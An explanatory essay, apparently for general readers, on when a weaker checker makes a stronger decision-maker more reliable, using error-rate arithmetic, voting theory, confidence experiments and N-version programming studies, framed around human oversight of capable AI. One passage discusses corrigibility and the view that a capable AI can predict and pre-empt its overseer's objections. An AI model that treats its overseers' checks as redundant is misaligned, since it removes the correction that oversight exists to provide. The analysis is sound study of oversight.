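# Can a weaker check make a stronger AI more reliable? When oversight reduces errors and when it adds nothing

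## What does it mean for a weaker process to check a stronger one?

To check an answer is to examine it with a process other than the one that produced it. For example, a pharmacist reads over a doctor's prescription, a test runs against a programmer's code, or a person reviews what an artificial intelligence (AI) system proposes to do. The checker, the process that examines the answers, is often worse than the decision-maker, the process that produces them, although most people expect it to be at least as good. Suppose the decision-maker gets 5% of yes/no questions wrong and the checker gets 20% of the same questions wrong. When they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, and more often than not it is the checker, so the decision-maker needs a reason to listen to it.

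### Accuracy and catch rate

We measure reliability by the error rate, the share of cases in which the final decision, after any check, is wrong. Without the checker, the error rate is 5%, so the checker helps only if the AI and the checker together have an error rate below 5%. The checker would have an error rate of 20% if it worked alone, but that doesn't determine whether it helps, because nobody proposes to use it alone.

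A checker's catch rate and its false alarms are more informative than its overall error rate. The catch rate, which medical statisticians call sensitivity, is the share of the decision-maker's errors that the checker objects to. A false alarm is an objection to a correct answer. Over 1,000 questions, the decision-maker makes 50 errors and gives 950 correct answers. A checker that gets 20% of the same questions wrong makes 200 mistakes, which can be divided between those two groups in very different ways.

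| Checker | Errors caught, of 50 | False alarms, of 950 | Checker's own wrong answers | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errs equally often whether the decision-maker is right or wrong | 40 | 190 | 200 | 80% |
| Never errs where the decision-maker errs | 50 | 200 | 200 | 100% |
| Always errs where the decision-maker errs | 0 | 150 | 200 | 0% |
| Repeats the decision-maker's answer | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0% |

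The checkers in the top three rows are equally accurate, but they catch anywhere from none of the errors to all of them because their own mistakes fall in different places. The checker in the bottom row would rank first by accuracy, at 95%, far ahead of the others, but it is useless because it never objects to anything.

A high catch rate alone doesn't show that a checker is useful. A checker that objects to every answer catches all 50 errors but also raises 950 false alarms. We need both the catch rate and the false alarm rate to judge how much weight an objection deserves. The next section combines them with the decision-maker's own 5% error rate.

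Counting errors also treats them as equally harmful, which they seldom are. Expected loss accounts for the difference by averaging the cost of errors over all questions. Suppose that 49 of the 50 errors cost $10 each and the last one costs $100,000. A checker that catches only the expensive error, and overturns no correct answer, has a catch rate of 2%. It lowers the error rate only from 5% to 4.9%, but it lowers the expected loss from about $100 per question to 49 cents.

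### A field where the overseers are already the weaker party

In research mathematics, a gap already exists between AI systems and the people who oversee them. On September 8, 2026, Quanta Magazine reported, mathematicians at OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents under their direction had found a "singularity" in the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million since 2000 for resolving the Navier-Stokes problem. Four weeks later, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

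The manuscripts still contained mistakes. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* (2026) reports that within a day OpenAI withdrew three of them over a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and affected two related ones, and revised 14 others. Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total. That figure counts only problems that somebody found, and some of the revisions were minor, so it isn't the model's error rate. The catch rate is also unknown, because computing it would require knowing how many errors everyone missed. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told *Scientific American* that he expects most of the work to prove correct or repairable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

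Accounts differ on who caught the sign error. Infobae credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems. If mathematicians who could not have written the proof caught the error, this is a case of a weaker checker catching a stronger decision-maker's mistake, but it may not be one if the audit relied on OpenAI's own models.

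### What happens after an objection

A checker with a given catch rate can help a lot or not at all, depending on what happens after it objects. There are four main arrangements, and the mathematical releases contain an example or near-example of each.

The mildest form of checking is advice. The decision-maker hears the objection and decides for itself, so advice can lower the error rate only if the decision-maker accepts good objections more readily than bad ones. OpenAI consulted an independent panel, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, about the release of the 722 manuscripts. The release did not depend on the panel endorsing the findings, and according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the panel has not endorsed them.

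A veto is stronger because the objection blocks the answer, whatever the decision-maker thinks of it. This is a form of deference, which means the checker's verdict settles what is done. The harm a veto can do depends on what happens when an answer is blocked. If the blocked action doesn't happen, a false alarm means a missed opportunity. But if every question must get a yes or a no, blocking one answer means giving the other. The final answer is then always the checker's, and the error rate rises from the decision-maker's 5% to the checker's 20%.

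OpenAI did not limit publication to results that had passed Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step of a mathematical argument, so Lean held no veto. About 42% of the main results come with a Lean version, according to Infobae's account of the repository. Even a strict veto covers only what the checker examined. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge studied the Navier-Stokes result and found that the Lean code does not correspond to the proof in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does reflect a genuine solution, so the computer seems to have verified a different proof from the one in the paper.

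Escalation sends a disputed case to a more careful examination before either side prevails. A false alarm then takes up the examiner's time instead of causing a correct answer to be rejected. That can still be a lot of time, since the three checkers that are wrong on 20% of questions would escalate between 150 and 250 of every 1,000 cases. OpenAI has arranged something close to escalation for its claimed proof, 1,147 pages long, about Yang-Mills theory, the mathematical framework beneath particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced of the proof before releasing it.

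Finally, an objection can prompt a correction after the answer has taken effect. Someone may repair the answer, or change the decision-maker so that it makes fewer such errors. The withdrawals and revisions of October worked this way. This arrangement suits mathematics because a manuscript can be withdrawn with little harm. A lethal dose of a drug can't be undone, so an objection that arrives afterwards can protect only later patients.

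### New information and separate reasoning

None of these arrangements helps if the checker's objections are no better than random. To raise useful objections, the checker has to use something that the decision-maker did not, and it can do that in two ways.

One thing a weaker checker can contribute is new information, meaning relevant evidence that the decision-maker lacks. For example, a doctor is about to prescribe penicillin to a child, and the mother says that the last course gave the child a rash. The reaction is not in the records. The mother would be far worse than the doctor at choosing drugs, but that hardly matters because she is contributing a fact, not a medical judgement. She can then leave the choice of drug to the doctor.

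The other is separate reasoning, which means reaching a verdict by a route that does not repeat the decision-maker's steps or mistakes. Suppose a waiter adds up eight prices in his head. He is nearly always right, and when he is wrong it is usually because he forgot to carry a ten. A diner rounds the same prices to the nearest euro and adds those. The diner's total is almost never exactly right, so by the usual measure the diner is much less accurate than the waiter. But rounding eight prices can shift the total by four euros at most, so a missing ten still stands out. The diner can catch the mistake without knowing anything the waiter doesn't, because the diner's method does not go wrong where the waiter's does.

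Information and a separate route to the answer are easy to confuse because a good checker often supplies both. The checker can pass on information in a sentence, and then the decision-maker has it too, but a separate route is useful only while it stays separate. If the waiter trained the diner to add bills as he does, the diner's totals would become more accurate, but the diner would also start to forget the tens, as the waiter does.

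In section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a check that adds nothing. A speaker is unsure whether he has remembered a train's departure time correctly, so he checks it by recalling how the timetable page looked. Wittgenstein objects that justification "consists in appealing to something independent". The remembered page could confirm the time only if the memory of the page were itself correct, and nothing has tested that memory. He compares the procedure to buying "several copies of the morning paper" to make sure that the news in it is true.

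He was asking whether a word for a private sensation could have a meaning that only one person was able to check, but the newspaper example also applies to error rates. If 5% of the paper's reports are false, the same reports are false in every other copy. A second copy is as accurate as the first but has a catch rate of zero, like the checker in the table that repeats the decision-maker's answer. Buying it is slightly worse than not checking at all, because the buyer may well become more confident without catching any errors.

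Comparing two printed copies of the same text can expose only errors that arose after printing, because the copies share the same history up to that point. If a smudge had turned a 3 into an 8 on the first copy, the second would still show the 3. Similarly, a check can expose only errors that arose after its history separated from that of the work it checks. Two readings of the same X-ray can correct a lapse of attention, but not an X-ray of the wrong patient.

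Two paragraphs later, Wittgenstein imagines someone who justifies the dimensions of an imagined bridge by imagining load tests on its material. The problem is slightly different from the one with the newspaper, because the person who chose the dimensions also supplies the test result. A false belief about the material's strength would therefore pass from the design into the test meant to expose it. An AI that asks itself what its overseer would say may have a similar problem.

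### Two positions on overseeing a capable AI

A human overseer of a very capable AI could resemble the mother with her fact about the rash, the diner with the rounded prices, or the second newspaper. People who think about AI safety disagree even about whether pressing an off switch, the plainest objection an overseer can make, carries any information. In *Corrigibility* (2017), an essay on AI systems that accept correction, the AI researcher Paul Christiano wants systems that help him find out whether he built the right AI and "correct any mistakes I made". But the AI he describes switches off because its overseer prefers it to, "not because it has received new evidence", and he expects smarter systems to be better at predicting their overseers. A commenter on the essay disagrees and calls the button "a valuable sensor", because a deliberate press is evidence that the person thinks the AI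 is pursuing the wrong thing.

One position is that a check catches errors the AI cannot detect in its own answers. On this view, the AI's mistakes come from the same data and patterns of reasoning as its correct answers, so it cannot tell them apart. Even a poor checker will object to some of these mistakes if it approaches the question differently.

The opposing position is that a sufficiently capable AI already has any information the check would provide. On this view, the AI has the overseer's evidence and can predict the overseer's objections, so it has accounted for them before anyone raises them.

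## Can a less accurate second opinion improve a more accurate first one?

We can settle part of this disagreement with arithmetic if the decision-maker and the checker make their mistakes independently. The decision-maker again has a 5% error rate. The checker, from the top row of the earlier table, errs on 20% of questions whether or not the decision-maker is right. Real checkers often catch fewer mistakes because they share some of the decision-maker's, so the figures below are somewhat optimistic.

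### Letting the checker override

The checker catches 40 errors and raises 190 false alarms per 1,000 questions, so it disagrees with the decision-maker on 23% of questions. The decision-maker is right in 83% of those disagreements. Always accepting the checker's answer therefore increases the error rate to 20%, which is worse than ignoring the checker.

The checker's verdicts are still informative. Before the checker responds, the decision-maker has a 5% chance of being wrong. An objection raises that to 17%, and agreement lowers it to 1.3%, because the checker agrees with 760 correct answers and only 10 wrong ones. But even when the checker objects, the decision-maker is more likely to be right than the checker.

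The same reasoning gives a condition for any checker. Write e for the decision-maker's error rate, c for the catch rate and f for the share of correct answers that draw a false alarm. Overriding the decision-maker after an objection lowers the error rate only if

c / f > (1 − e) / e.

With e at 5%, the right-hand side is 19, so the checker would have to be 19 times as likely to object to an error as to a correct answer. Ours is only four times as likely (80% against 20%). When errors are independent, the catch rate is the checker's accuracy and the false alarm rate is its error rate, so a single checker can meet the condition only if it is more accurate than the decision-maker.

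A checker that seldom objects can do better if its objections are usually right. Suppose a program looks for one kind of mistake, catches only 20% of all errors and objects to 0.5% of the correct answers. The ratio of those two rates is 40. Overriding the decision-maker whenever the program objects would correct 10 errors and introduce about five, which lowers the error rate to about 4.5%.

### Weighing several opinions

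Several weak checkers can outvote a strong decision-maker if enough of them agree. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, worked out how many it takes. If opinions on a yes-or-no question are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the most accurate rule gives each opinion the weight ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability that its holder is right, and picks the answer with the greater total weight.

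The logarithm comes from the way independent evidence combines. An opinion that is right 80% of the time multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by 80/20, or 4. A second such opinion for the same answer multiplies them by 4 again. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the opinions can work like weighted votes.

The decision-maker's weight is ln(95/5), or 2.94, and the checker's is ln(80/20), or 1.39. One objection leaves the odds at 19 to 4 in the decision-maker's favour, and two leave them at 19 to 16. A third changes them to 64 to 19 against the decision-maker. So the best rule with three independent checkers is to overturn an answer only when all three object. All three object to about 26 of the 50 errors and 8 of the 950 correct answers, so the rule lowers the error rate from 5% to 3.2%.

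If the decision-maker and two checkers have equal votes and decide by simple majority, their error rate is 5.6%, slightly worse than the decision-maker's alone. *Are Two Better than One?* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 2017) restates the condition for a group of three, which is that a majority vote beats the best member when the other two members' weights add up to more than the best member's. The combined weight of two 80% checkers is just below the decision-maker's 2.94, but two checkers who are right 82% of the time would exceed it.

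Shapley and Grofman give an example in which even much weaker members improve a group's accuracy. Two people are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A simple majority of all five is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than either strong member alone. The best rule is right 92.7% of the time. It follows the two strong members when they agree and uses a majority vote of the other three to break the tie when they don't.

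### Deferring only when unsure

A single decision-maker can also face evenly balanced questions, which an average accuracy of 95% doesn't reveal. Suppose its confidence is calibrated, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It is 99% confident on 900 of 1,000 questions and 59% confident on the other 100. Its overall accuracy is still 95%, but 41 of its 50 errors are among those 100 questions.

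On those 100 questions, the 80% checker is more accurate than the decision-maker. If the decision-maker defers to it there and ignores it everywhere else, the 41 errors fall to 20. The other 900 questions still contribute 9 errors, so the overall error rate falls from 5% to 2.9%. The log-odds rule leads to the same policy, because the checker's weight is always 1.39, while the decision-maker's is 4.60 when it is 99% confident and 0.36 when it is 59% confident.

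This gain depends on the decision-maker identifying which answers are doubtful. If it deferred on a random tenth of the questions, its error rate would rise to 6.5%. The checker also has to be reasonably accurate on the questions that are hard for the decision-maker. A checker that scored 60% on those questions and 82% elsewhere would still average 80%, but deferring to it would remove only one error per 1,000 questions.

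Selective deference therefore does not fit either of the two positions on overseeing a capable AI very well. A weaker checker can be useful because the decision-maker can identify a small group of answers that contains most of its errors, even though it cannot tell which answers in that group are wrong.

### Escalating disagreements

Escalation doesn't require confidence from the decision-maker, because the checker's objections identify the doubtful cases. The disputed 23% of questions contain 40 of the 50 errors, or 80%. Settling every dispute by further examination lowers the error rate if the examination produces fewer than 40 errors in the 230 disputed cases, or 17%.

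A decision-maker with a 5% overall error rate is wrong on 17% of the disputed cases, so an examiner who decides those cases improves on it by erring on fewer than 17% of them. That is a surprisingly easy standard. Out of 1,000 cases, an examiner who errs on 10% of the disputed ones leaves 23 errors. Another 10 errors are coincident failures, in which the decision-maker errs and the checker doesn't object, so the overall error rate is 3.3%. Even a perfect examiner couldn't reduce it below 1%, because the coincident failures never reach the examiner.

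The examiner's 17% has to hold for disputed cases, which may be harder than average. An examiner who repeated the decision-maker's reasoning would reach the same wrong answers, so the 230 examinations would remove no errors.

### When errors become rare

As the decision-maker improves, the same checker's objections become less likely to be right. The checker's accuracy and catch rate don't change, but the decision-maker makes fewer errors for it to catch and gives slightly more correct answers for it to wrongly reject. The table shows this effect over 100,000 questions.

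| Decision-maker's error rate | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of objections that are justified | Independent checkers needed to outvote it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,000 | 19,000 | 17% | 3 |
| 1% | 800 | 19,800 | 3.9% | 4 |
| 0.1% | 80 | 19,980 | 0.4% | 5 |

At an error rate of 0.1%, only about one objection in 250 is justified. Escalation also becomes difficult, because an examiner would have to review about 20,000 disputes to find 80 errors, and would do more harm than good unless it misjudged fewer than 0.4% of the disputes.

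Catching more errors would hardly help, because even a checker that caught all 100 would still raise almost 20,000 false alarms. For most of its objections to be right, the 80% checker would have to object to fewer than 0.08% of correct answers, instead of 20%. A veto can still be worth having at these odds if a mistaken action does far more harm than a blocked one, but it would raise the error rate.

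The last column is more encouraging. If the stronger AI's error rate falls fiftyfold, outvoting it takes only two more checkers, because each independent checker multiplies the odds by four. But it is difficult to find five checkers whose mistakes are independent.

### What happens when people share their confidence

So far, the checker has given only a verdict. People who disagree usually also convey how sure they are. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) tested whether this lets a pair outperform its better member. Each pair saw two brief displays, each with six striped patches. One patch in one of the displays had slightly higher contrast than the rest, and each person chose the display they thought contained it. If their choices differed, they talked until they agreed.

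The researchers measured sensitivity, which is how sharply a person's choices respond to differences in contrast. In all 15 pairs in the first experiment, the weaker member had more than half the sensitivity of the stronger. The pairs' joint decisions were more sensitive than those of their better members.

In the second experiment, with 11 pairs, the researchers secretly added visual noise to one person's display, to both or to neither. Pairs still did better than their stronger member when the noise was equal. When only one display was noisy, they did not reliably do better, and in most cases where the weaker member had less than 40% of the stronger member's sensitivity, the pair did worse than the stronger member alone.

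Two further experiments separated the effect of talking from the effect of learning who was usually right. In one, 14 pairs could share only their choices, and they learned the correct answer after each trial. They did no better than the more accurate member of each pair, which is roughly what you would calculate for combining two verdicts with no other information. In the other, 11 pairs could talk but never learned the correct answers, and they still did better than their more accurate members.

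A model in which the members share their confidence and give it equal weight fitted the three experiments in which pairs could talk. The pairs who exchanged only their choices fell well short of the sensitivity it predicts. Let s₁ be the stronger member's sensitivity and s₂ the weaker's. Each person's impression is the true contrast difference plus random noise, and their confidence depends on the impression divided by their own usual amount of noise. After that division, the signal in each confidence value is proportional to its owner's sensitivity, while the noise has size 1. Adding the two values gives a signal of s₁ + s₂. The independent noises partly cancel, so together they have size √2 rather than 2. The pair's sensitivity is therefore

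(s₁ + s₂) / √2.

The pair's sensitivity exceeds the stronger member's, s₁, only if the weaker member's, s₂, is greater than (√2 − 1) × s₁, or about 41% of s₁. Below that point, the pair does worse than the stronger member would alone. The pair can't correct for this because a person's confidence reflects both what they saw and how reliable their eyesight is, and the listener can't separate the two.

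A pair that knew each member's sensitivity could multiply each member's confidence by that sensitivity before adding. The pair's sensitivity would then be √(s₁² + s₂²), which is never lower than s₁. If the weaker member has 20% of the stronger's sensitivity, equal weighting lowers the pair's sensitivity to 85% of the stronger member's, while optimal weighting raises it to 102%. Bahrami and colleagues advise people with very different sensitivities to rely on the better member alone. That is good advice for people who weight their confidence equally, but it gives up the 2% gain from optimal weighting.

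We can apply these formulas to the earlier decision-maker and checker, which were 95% and 80% accurate. If every question were a contrast judgement of the same difficulty, those accuracies would correspond to a sensitivity ratio of 51%. Adding the confidence of both with equal weight would cut the error rate from 5% to 3.9%, and optimal weighting would cut it to 3.2%. If the checker were less than about 75% accurate, equal weighting would raise the error rate. These figures assume that an AI and its overseer behave like two people looking at faint patches, which nobody in these experiments checked. But they show how much it can help to use a checker's degree of confidence as well as its verdict, even when its errors are independent and its accuracy is unchanged.

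### Following the more confident member

Two people may not need to talk to each other to get this gain. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, gave the same visual task to 38 people who worked alone and rated their confidence in each answer. He matched them by accuracy into 19 pairs who never met, put their confidence ratings on a common scale and took the more confident person's answer on each trial. Those answers were right 69.88% of the time, compared with 67.82% for the more accurate member of each pair. The method beat that member in 18 of the 19 pairs.

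The gain was only about two percentage points, and the matching meant that neither member was much weaker than the other. The result shows that confidence can identify the better answer on a given question, but not that following confidence works for a pair as unequal as ours.

Choosing the answer of the more confident member of a pair can also fail badly. Koriat reanalysed experiments in which people judged which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger, and separated the items that most people got wrong. On those items, the more confident member was right 19.9% of the time, compared with 26.6% for the better member and 31.9% for the less confident member.

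His explanation is that confidence tracks how popular an answer is rather than whether it is correct. People judge from the considerations that come to mind, and they feel sure when most of these support the same answer. Since people draw on much the same considerations, a misleading one leads most of them to the same wrong answer and makes them confident in it. For example, someone might be sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

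For selective deference, this means a decision-maker's confidence may be well calibrated on average but misleading on a particular class of questions. Reversing the rule on those questions would help, but one would first have to identify them.

### Good's theorem

The losses in these examples come from using the second opinion badly. The statistician I. J. Good proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) that free evidence never lowers expected utility for someone who uses it correctly. Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931 (Torsell 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*).

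The proof compares two ways of choosing. A person who decides without the evidence must choose one act and stick to it whatever the evidence would have been. A person who looks first can choose the best act for each possible result. In symbols, let f(j, k) be what act j contributes to expected utility in the cases where the evidence turns out to be k. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

The left side can't be smaller than the right, because the person who looks can still choose the same act whatever the result. It is larger only if some result would change the choice.

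The checker's verdict is evidence of this kind, and the options are to keep the decision-maker's answer or change it. The values below are for 100 questions, with a right answer worth 1 and a wrong one worth 0.

| Decision-maker's confidence | Checker's verdict | Right answers if it keeps its own | Right answers if it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Agrees | 76 | 1 |
| 95% | Objects | 19 | 4 |
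| 59% | Agrees | 47.2 | 8.2 |
| 59% | Objects | 11.8 | 32.8 |

At 95% confidence, keeping the answer is better in both rows, so the checker's verdict makes no difference. At 59%, an objection should change the answer, which raises the number of right answers from 59 to 80. The theorem rules out a loss from a weaker checker but does not guarantee a gain.

It holds only if gathering the evidence takes little or no effort, which is not true of 230 careful examinations per 1,000 questions. Gathering the evidence must also leave the situation unchanged. Skyrms illustrates this second condition in *The Value of Knowledge* with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and says he is sure it is dry because he has just lit it.

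The decision-maker must also update by Bayes' rule, which determines how far evidence should shift a probability, and then choose the act that is then best. It must be certain in advance that it will do both. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who would do better not to look at the evidence, because he would draw the right conclusion from it and then deliberately pick the worst option.

The theorem also depends on the choice of decision theory. Skyrms shows that it fails under evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by how good the outcome is likely to be given that one chooses them, even if the act does not cause the outcome. In his example, a fairly reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if she expects the player to take that box alone. A second box visibly holds $1,000. A player who peeks into the closed box will take both boxes whatever is there, so agreeing to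 peek is evidence that the million is missing. An evidential decision theorist therefore declines to peek, even though peeking is free.

A decision-maker with a weaker checker will probably find correct weighting the hardest condition to meet. The theorem calculates expected utility from the decision-maker's own probabilities, which may be wrong. A decision-maker that believed our 80% accurate checker was 96% accurate would defer to it in every dispute, expecting to gain, and would make four times as many errors. To weight an objection correctly, the decision-maker needs to know how often the checker is also wrong when the decision-maker is wrong. The checker's overall accuracy gives that rate only if their errors are independent.

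## What do shared mistakes cost, and how can independence be measured?

Most of the calculations so far assumed that the decision-maker and the checker make mistakes independently, so that the chance that both fail is the product of their error rates. With error rates of 5% and 20%, both fail on 1% of questions (0.05 × 0.20). These coincident failures are the errors that draw no objection.

Whether a checker is independent depends on both the system it checks and the set of cases. For example, two doctors from the same medical school might make unrelated mistakes about broken wrists but the same mistake about a tropical disease that their course left out.

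### How hard cases make failures coincide

Software engineers needed a theory of coincident failures because of N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to one another. The programs run side by side, and the majority output is used. If each of three programs fails once in 1,000 runs and the failures are independent, two or more fail together in only about three runs in a million.

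Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why independence is unlikely even if the teams never communicate. They imagined a large population of programmers who all write to one specification. Some inputs defeat hardly any of their programs and others defeat many. Let θ(x) be the share of programs that fail on input x. Two programs picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)², and averaging over all inputs gives

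E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The first term is the value expected under independence. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies from input to input and is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Chance picks one of two conditions, and each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one and 60% under the other. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails together 26% of the time, instead of the 25% expected if they were independent. This happens because the coins face the same condition, even though they don't influence each other.

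A small excess like this can matter a lot when failures are rare. In one of their examples, the average program fails twice in 10,000 runs, and a few inputs cause up to a tenth of the programs to fail. Five programs that vote then fail about a hundred times less often than one. If their failures were independent, they would fail more than 100,000 times less often. Getting below one failure in a billion runs would take 17 programs, instead of the five that would be enough under independence.

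A checker usually differs from a decision-maker more than one programmer differs from another, so each needs its own measure of difficulty. Let b(x) be the chance that the decision-maker errs on case x, and t(x) the chance that the checker misses the error. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article about AI systems that write, defend and test software, applies Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning to such pairs:

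P(coincident failure) = E[b] E[t] + Cov(b, t).

The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive if b and t tend to be high on the same cases and negative if they tend to be high on different ones. The formula assumes that the two failures are unrelated on any single case, which is false if, for example, the decision-maker's explanation persuades the checker to accept a wrong answer.

Cases that are hard for both processes make the covariance positive. If both processes do worse on the harder of two cases, their failure rates b and t both rise from the easier case to the harder, and the product of the two increases is positive. The covariance is half the average of that product over all pairs of cases. It is zero if every case is equally hard for at least one of the processes, so a checker that missed 20% of errors on every case would be independent of any decision-maker.

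We can see the cost in the decision-maker that deferred when unsure. It errs on 1% of the easy nine tenths of questions and 41% of the hard tenth. Suppose the checker is wrong on 12% of the easy questions and 92% of the hard ones, which still averages 20%. The share of questions on which both fail is now

0.9 × 1% × 12% + 0.1 × 41% × 92% = 3.9%.

If their errors were independent, the model and the checker would both be wrong on 1% of questions, but the covariance adds 2.9 points. The checker therefore misses 39 of the 50 errors the model makes per 1,000 questions, and the catch rate falls from 80% to 22%, even though the checker is as accurate as before.

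A checker can be wrong on 92% of yes/no questions only if the questions are misleading, like the items on which Koriat's more confident volunteers did worse. The figure is less strange for someone reviewing a long proof or program, who can miss 92% of the subtle flaws simply by not noticing them.

### Methods that fail in different places

The covariance can also be negative. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the theory to programs developed by different methods. If inputs that are hard for one method are easy for another, the two programs can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. The theory shows that this is possible, but not which methods will achieve it.

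A spelling checker and a typist tend to fail on different words. The typist makes most slips in long, unusual words, which the checker catches most reliably because a misspelt long word is hardly ever another real word. The checker does worst with short words, where a slip can turn "form" into "from", but the typist seldom gets those wrong. A very simple monitor of an AI system could be useful in the same way, by reliably catching the kinds of mistakes the system makes most often.

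The table compares three checkers that are each right 80% of the time. The decision-maker is the same throughout and is wrong 5% of the time when it works alone. In the bottom row, the three checkers err independently of one another on any single question.

| | Wrong on 20% of all questions | Wrong on 12% of easy, 92% of hard | Wrong on 22% of easy, 2% of hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coincident failures per 1,000 questions | 10 | 39 | 3 |
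| Catch rate | 80% | 22% | 94% |
| Share of objections that are justified | 17% | 6.5% | 19% |
| Error rate if an examiner who errs on 10% of disputes settles them | 3.3% | 5.6% | 2.7% |
| Error rate if the decision-maker defers on hard questions | 2.9% | 10.1% | 1.1% |
| Error rate if three such checkers must all object to overturn an answer | 3.2% | 9.1% | 1.7% |

With the checker in the middle column, all three arrangements are worse than having no checker, even the rule of waiting for three objections, which was the best possible rule when errors were independent. Most of the harm comes from the hard questions, where the checkers object to correct answers and approve wrong ones.

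A decision-maker that knew these rates could still benefit from the checker by treating its agreement on a hard question as a warning. The two agree on about 42 of the 100 hard questions, and on 38 of those both are wrong. Good's theorem implies this benefit, since the verdict is still evidence. But a decision-maker that assumed independence would become more confident when the two agreed on a hard question, even though those answers are usually wrong.

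*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes two ways to try to make teams' mistakes differ. Engineers can let the teams work freely and hope their mistakes differ by chance, or they can require different tools and programming languages. Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 families, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping teams apart would restrict communication between software and system engineers, who find mistakes in the requirements by talking to each other.

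### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Some engineers relied on independence before anyone had tested it properly. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for signalling around Gothenburg and switched the lights to red if the results differed. That protects the trains unless both programs fail at once. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, set out to measure how often that happens.

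In the experiment, students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to decide whether to launch an interceptor by checking radar data against 15 geometric conditions. The students knew the purpose of the experiment and were told not to discuss the work with one another. Twenty-seven programs passed the 200 random tests required for inclusion, nine from Virginia and 18 from Irvine.

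The researchers then ran every program on the same million random inputs. A program failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests. Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 passed more than 99.9% of the tests.

But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. The published statistics imply that this would have happened on about 126 tests if the programs had failed independently, so shared failures were about ten times as common as expected. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

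The results also show why independence is a property of a pair of programs. One Irvine program failed 936 tests, including all 323 that one Virginia program failed. It shared only three failures with another Virginia program, which failed 1,149 tests. If failures were independent, it would probably have shared none with the first and about one with the second. The Irvine program would therefore be a very poor check on the first Virginia program but a reasonable one on the second, and no one could tell this from its own accuracy of 99.9%.

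Many of the shared failures came from mistakes that a competent person could easily make. To test whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can check whether the angle at one of them is zero or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180. This caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not in the limited-precision arithmetic of a computer.

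About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. If testing does this, making programs more reliable would also make their remaining failures more alike.

Students wrote the programs, but inexperience may not explain the shared faults. The participant with the most experience of such systems wrote a program with several faults that also appeared in others. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than independence implies, not that it fails.

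### The same experiment with AI coding agents

Writing several versions of a program used to cost several times as much as writing one. Language models have made programs so cheap that people have begun experimenting with multiple versions again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment, this time using coding agents, AI systems that write, run and revise programs.

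Five agent systems, which used 23 language models between them, received the original specification. Each model had to write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, for a total of 69 attempts. The 48 programs that passed 200 tests then ran on a million random inputs.

Of those 48 programs, 27 never failed. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, while 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was in two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, and the first can be much larger when the points are almost in line. Other shared failures came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to measure an angle.

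Ron and colleagues then tested all 17,296 groups of three programs, where each group decided by majority vote. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a group of three failed on 131. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

Voting therefore removed two thirds of the failures, but independence would have removed almost all of them. The 115 predicted coincidences average about 0.1 for each of the 1,128 possible pairs. A group of three contains three pairs, so it would fail on about 0.3 inputs, not 131. The ratio of 131 to 0.3 is far larger than the ratio of 429 to 115 because the 429 counts each input once, whether two programs failed on it or 20.

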